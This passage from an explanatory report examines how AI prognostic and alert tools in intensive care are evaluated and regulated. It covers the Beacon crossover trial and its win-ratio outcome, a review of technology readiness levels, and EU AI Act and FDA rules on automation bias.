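Randomising sub-units reduces this problem as long as staff stay in one sub-unit. A consultant who covers both will carry what she has learned from Beacon into the sub-unit without it. Four sub-units are also too few for randomisation to even out the differences between them, so the researchers use a crossover to compare each sub-unit with itself, with and without Beacon. If one sub-unit takes more heart-surgery patients, it will do so in both periods.

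*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised crossover trials* (2018) recommends the design for low-risk interventions in intensive care. Whether Beacon is low-risk depends on how staff respond when it gives no alert. An alert added to normal monitoring probably does little harm beyond the interruption. But if staff start to take the lack of an alert as reassurance, the system can cause omission errors.

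The trial has probably started. The most recent copy of ETH Zurich's registration lists it as recruiting, with a start date of 1 December 2025, although other copies still say it has not begun. According to Syfrah's older copy, the researchers originally planned to start in August 2025 and finish collecting data for the main outcome in May 2027. The four-month delay may push back that end date too. The registry classes the trial as observational even though it assigns an intervention at random, so someone searching only for randomised trials could miss it.

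### Counting wins and losses

The main outcome in the Beacon trial is a win ratio. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) attributes the method to Pocock and colleagues, who derived it from an earlier test by Finkelstein and Schoenfeld. Researchers pair every patient in one group with every patient in the other and decide who did better, starting with the most serious outcome:

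win ratio = pairs in which the Beacon patient did better / pairs in which the control patient did better

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 favours Beacon. According to Syfrah, the researchers compare each pair in up to three steps, using data from the first 28 days:

1. A patient who is alive beats one who has died.
2. If both are alive or both are dead, the winner is the one with fewer newly failing organ systems, meaning those whose SOFA score rose to 3 or more during the stay.
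3. If that is also a tie, the winner is the one with the lower sum of the worst circulatory and respiratory SOFA scores.

An invented example with three patients in each group shows how this works.

| Patient | After 28 days | Newly failing organs | Worst circulatory plus respiratory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon A | Dead | 3 | 8 |
| Beacon B | Alive | 1 | 5 |
| Beacon C | Alive | 0 | 3 |
| Control X | Dead | 2 | 7 |
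| Control Y | Alive | 2 | 6 |
| Control Z | Alive | 0 | 4 |

These six patients form nine pairs.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss (organs) | Loss (death) | Loss (death) |
| B | Win (death) | Win (organs) | Loss (organs) |
| C | Win (death) | Win (organs) | Win (score) |

Beacon has five wins and four losses, so its win ratio is 1.25, but one patient in three died in each group. Deaths gave each group two wins, and the number of failing organs gave each group two more. Beacon's whole advantage comes from the pair C and Z, whose scores differ by one point.

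A real trial has hundreds of thousands of pairs, but most of them will also depend on organ scores. If 16% of patients die in both groups, only about 27% of pairs contain one survivor and one death, and the other 73% go on to the comparison of organ scores. A positive result would therefore not show by itself that Beacon saves lives. Fandino, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient statistical analysis of trial designs*, make the same criticism of ordinary composite outcomes, which combine several events and hide the effect on each. The Beacon researchers will report deaths separately as a secondary outcome.

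Using deaths alone would make a realistic benefit hard to detect. With about 980 patients in each group and a death rate of 16%, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it was around 4.5 percentage points, and clustering could mean it had to be larger. That is more than a quarter of all deaths, and few alert systems are likely to prevent that many. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* reports that the win ratio can give a trial more statistical power than a single outcome does.

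Pocock, in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, stresses that the method is valid only if the order of outcomes makes clinical sense. Few people would dispute putting death first, but the organ scores are more debatable because they partly record treatment. A patient on noradrenaline gets at least 3 points for circulation, so a doctor who responds to an alert by starting the drug early raises the score. If that prevents a worse collapse, the patient has benefited but may still lose the comparison. The researchers plan to keep the outcome assessors unaware of the groups, but this does not solve the problem because the assessors would still score the recorded dose.

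The researchers compare patients only within the same band of APACHE scores. Otherwise, a Beacon patient recovering from routine surgery could "win" against a control patient who arrived close to death, and that comparison would not measure the alert system's effect.

### Habits that survive the swap

After each swap, the researchers enrol nobody for two weeks, a gap called a wash-out. They stop following patients who are still in a sub-unit when it changes over or who move between units. This keeps each patient in one group, but it cuts short the follow-up of those who stay longest, who tend to be among the sickest. The loss should affect both groups about equally unless Beacon changes how long patients stay.

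After two weeks, most of the patients may be new, but the earlier alerts may still affect how staff work. Skills learned from the alerts would make the trial understate Beacon's benefit, while lost vigilance, as suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study, would make it overstate the benefit. A baseline measured after deployment has the same problem.

The design allows a partial check for lost vigilance, because the control sub-units in the first period have not yet used Beacon, while those in the second period have just stopped using it. If the second set does clearly worse with similar patients, lost vigilance is a possible explanation, but a bad winter could also be the cause. With only two sub-units in each set, the comparison can detect only a large effect. Asking the staff for forecasts in both control periods would be more informative, because the researchers could compare the answers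 with the accuracy they measured in AI4ICU-Obs.

The trial will also not show why Beacon succeeds or fails, and its results will come from one hospital, whose researchers helped build the system.

### How few tools get this far

In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. They rated each study using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed and others adapted for intensive care.

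| Readiness level | Stage | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | From describing the problem to building a model | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | Validation on data from elsewhere | 302 (24%) |
| 6 | Live testing with the output hidden from staff | 5 |
| 7 | Feasibility in the clinical workflow | 5 |
| 8 | Effectiveness in practice | 15 |
| 9 | Full integration into care | 0 |

Only 25 studies, or 2%, went beyond validation, and five of those were silent-mode studies. The share that did so rose from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024. One obstacle is that most funding goes to new models instead of existing ones. Public databases also make new models easy to build, and 46% of the studies that developed a model used a version of MIMIC, which holds records from a Boston hospital.

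The figures are even lower for prognosis. About a third of the studies at level 5 or below predicted mortality, but none of the 25 above level 5 did. Thirteen of those 25 analysed images or video, which a clinician can often look at to check the output. Berkhout and colleagues also found no reinforcement-learning model in clinical use. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning model, so XP2 would take it further towards clinical use than any such model in the review.

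The review counts publications rather than tools in use. None of its 27 studies on readmission went beyond level 5, although Amsterdam UMC was already using Pacmed Critical. The absence of level 9 studies is therefore compatible with ICUs using AI, and may mean that hospitals adopt tools without publishing the later stages of testing. Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models from one stage to the next, so the review can't show how many tools skipped a stage.

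The readiness scale also has no level for measuring how accurate clinicians are without the tool, so a model could move from level 1 to level 9 without anyone asking clinicians for a forecast.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

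These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, so it applies to most prognostic tools.

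Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but the experiments suggest that awareness is not enough. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still scored worse when the recommendations contained errors. A provider could satisfy the article's wording with a warning in the manual and a training module. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians follow wrong predictions, or how accurate they were before they had the tool.

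European law requires manufacturers of medical devices to evaluate their products clinically. Pacmed Critical went through certification under the European CE mark, and ICU clinicians in Amsterdam took part in its user testing. This process assesses whether the product is safe and performs as its maker claims, but it does not require each hospital that buys the product to measure how well its own staff predict readmission.

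In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a tool that reads an ECG directly, does not qualify.

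The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software that gives a single answer or supports urgent decisions, and it treated software that calculates the risk of a specific condition as a device. It relaxed parts of this guidance in January 2026, including its position on single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate. Both versions cover which products the FDA regulates, not how a hospital should test its clinicians.

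The law rests on the assumption that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently. This is doubtful for prognosis, because a list of risk factors can be accurate while the probability beside it is wrong. FDA approval does not guarantee published evidence either. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 2% of approved AI products had a detailed scientific publication on their safety and efficacy.

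None of these rules requires a hospital to measure clinicians' unaided accuracy before it installs a prognostic tool. Separate FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans comes closest. It recommends that manufacturers compare readers' performance with and without the software. The manufacturer tests a sample of readers once, before the product goes on sale, so the hospital learns how much the software helped those readers but not how accurate its own readers are.
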